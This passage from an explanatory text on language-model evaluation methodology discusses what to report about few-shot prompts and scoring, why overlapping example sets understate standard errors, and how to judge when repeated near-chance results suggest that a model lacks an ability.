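- every prompt that the researchers tried, including those they discarded, and the rule that picked the final one
- the number of labelled cases behind those choices, and whether any were also test items
- the scoring rule, the chance level, the count of each predicted label and the share of outputs without a readable answer

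The last item matters because many evaluations mark an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Saved outputs let others rescore such answers. Publishing the prompt takes little space. For instance, the appendix to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) prints its templates and the examples used in them.

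An error bar also needs an explanation, because it may not measure what readers assume. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) reports the average and standard error of five runs with different example sets, which is better than reporting a single run. But the sets overlap. With two examples per prompt, the first run uses examples 0 and 1, the next uses 1 and 2, and so on. With five, consecutive runs share four examples. The runs are not independent, so the standard error probably understates how much the score would change with entirely new examples.

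### When every example set fails

If ten clean, varied sets all score near chance, bad luck with the examples is probably not the cause. If a fraction q of possible sets would work, M random sets all fail with probability (1 − q)^M, as in the earlier calculation for DiSP. If half of them would work, ten sets would all fail only about 0.1% of the time. Ten failures suggest, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of sets work, and 30 failures lower that limit to about 10%. Good sets may still exist, but picking examples at random from this pool probably won't find one quickly.

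This calculation covers only sets like the ones tested. All ten may share the same label names, layout, number of examples and scoring program, and redrawing examples can't correct a fault in any of these. OPT's 30.9%, for example, came from a format that the model handled badly. The pool may also lack a kind of example that the task requires. A small test can miss a weak ability, however many example sets one averages.

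It is more likely that the model lacks the ability if it also fails with no examples, with other label names and formats, and after calibration, while similar models succeed under the same conditions. The evidence is stronger still if the model does well on an easier version of the task with the same layout, because the layout and scoring must then work. Even so, these tests only show what the model can do when prompted. Further training on the task might still produce good results, by teaching the model something new or by helping it make better use of what it had already learned.
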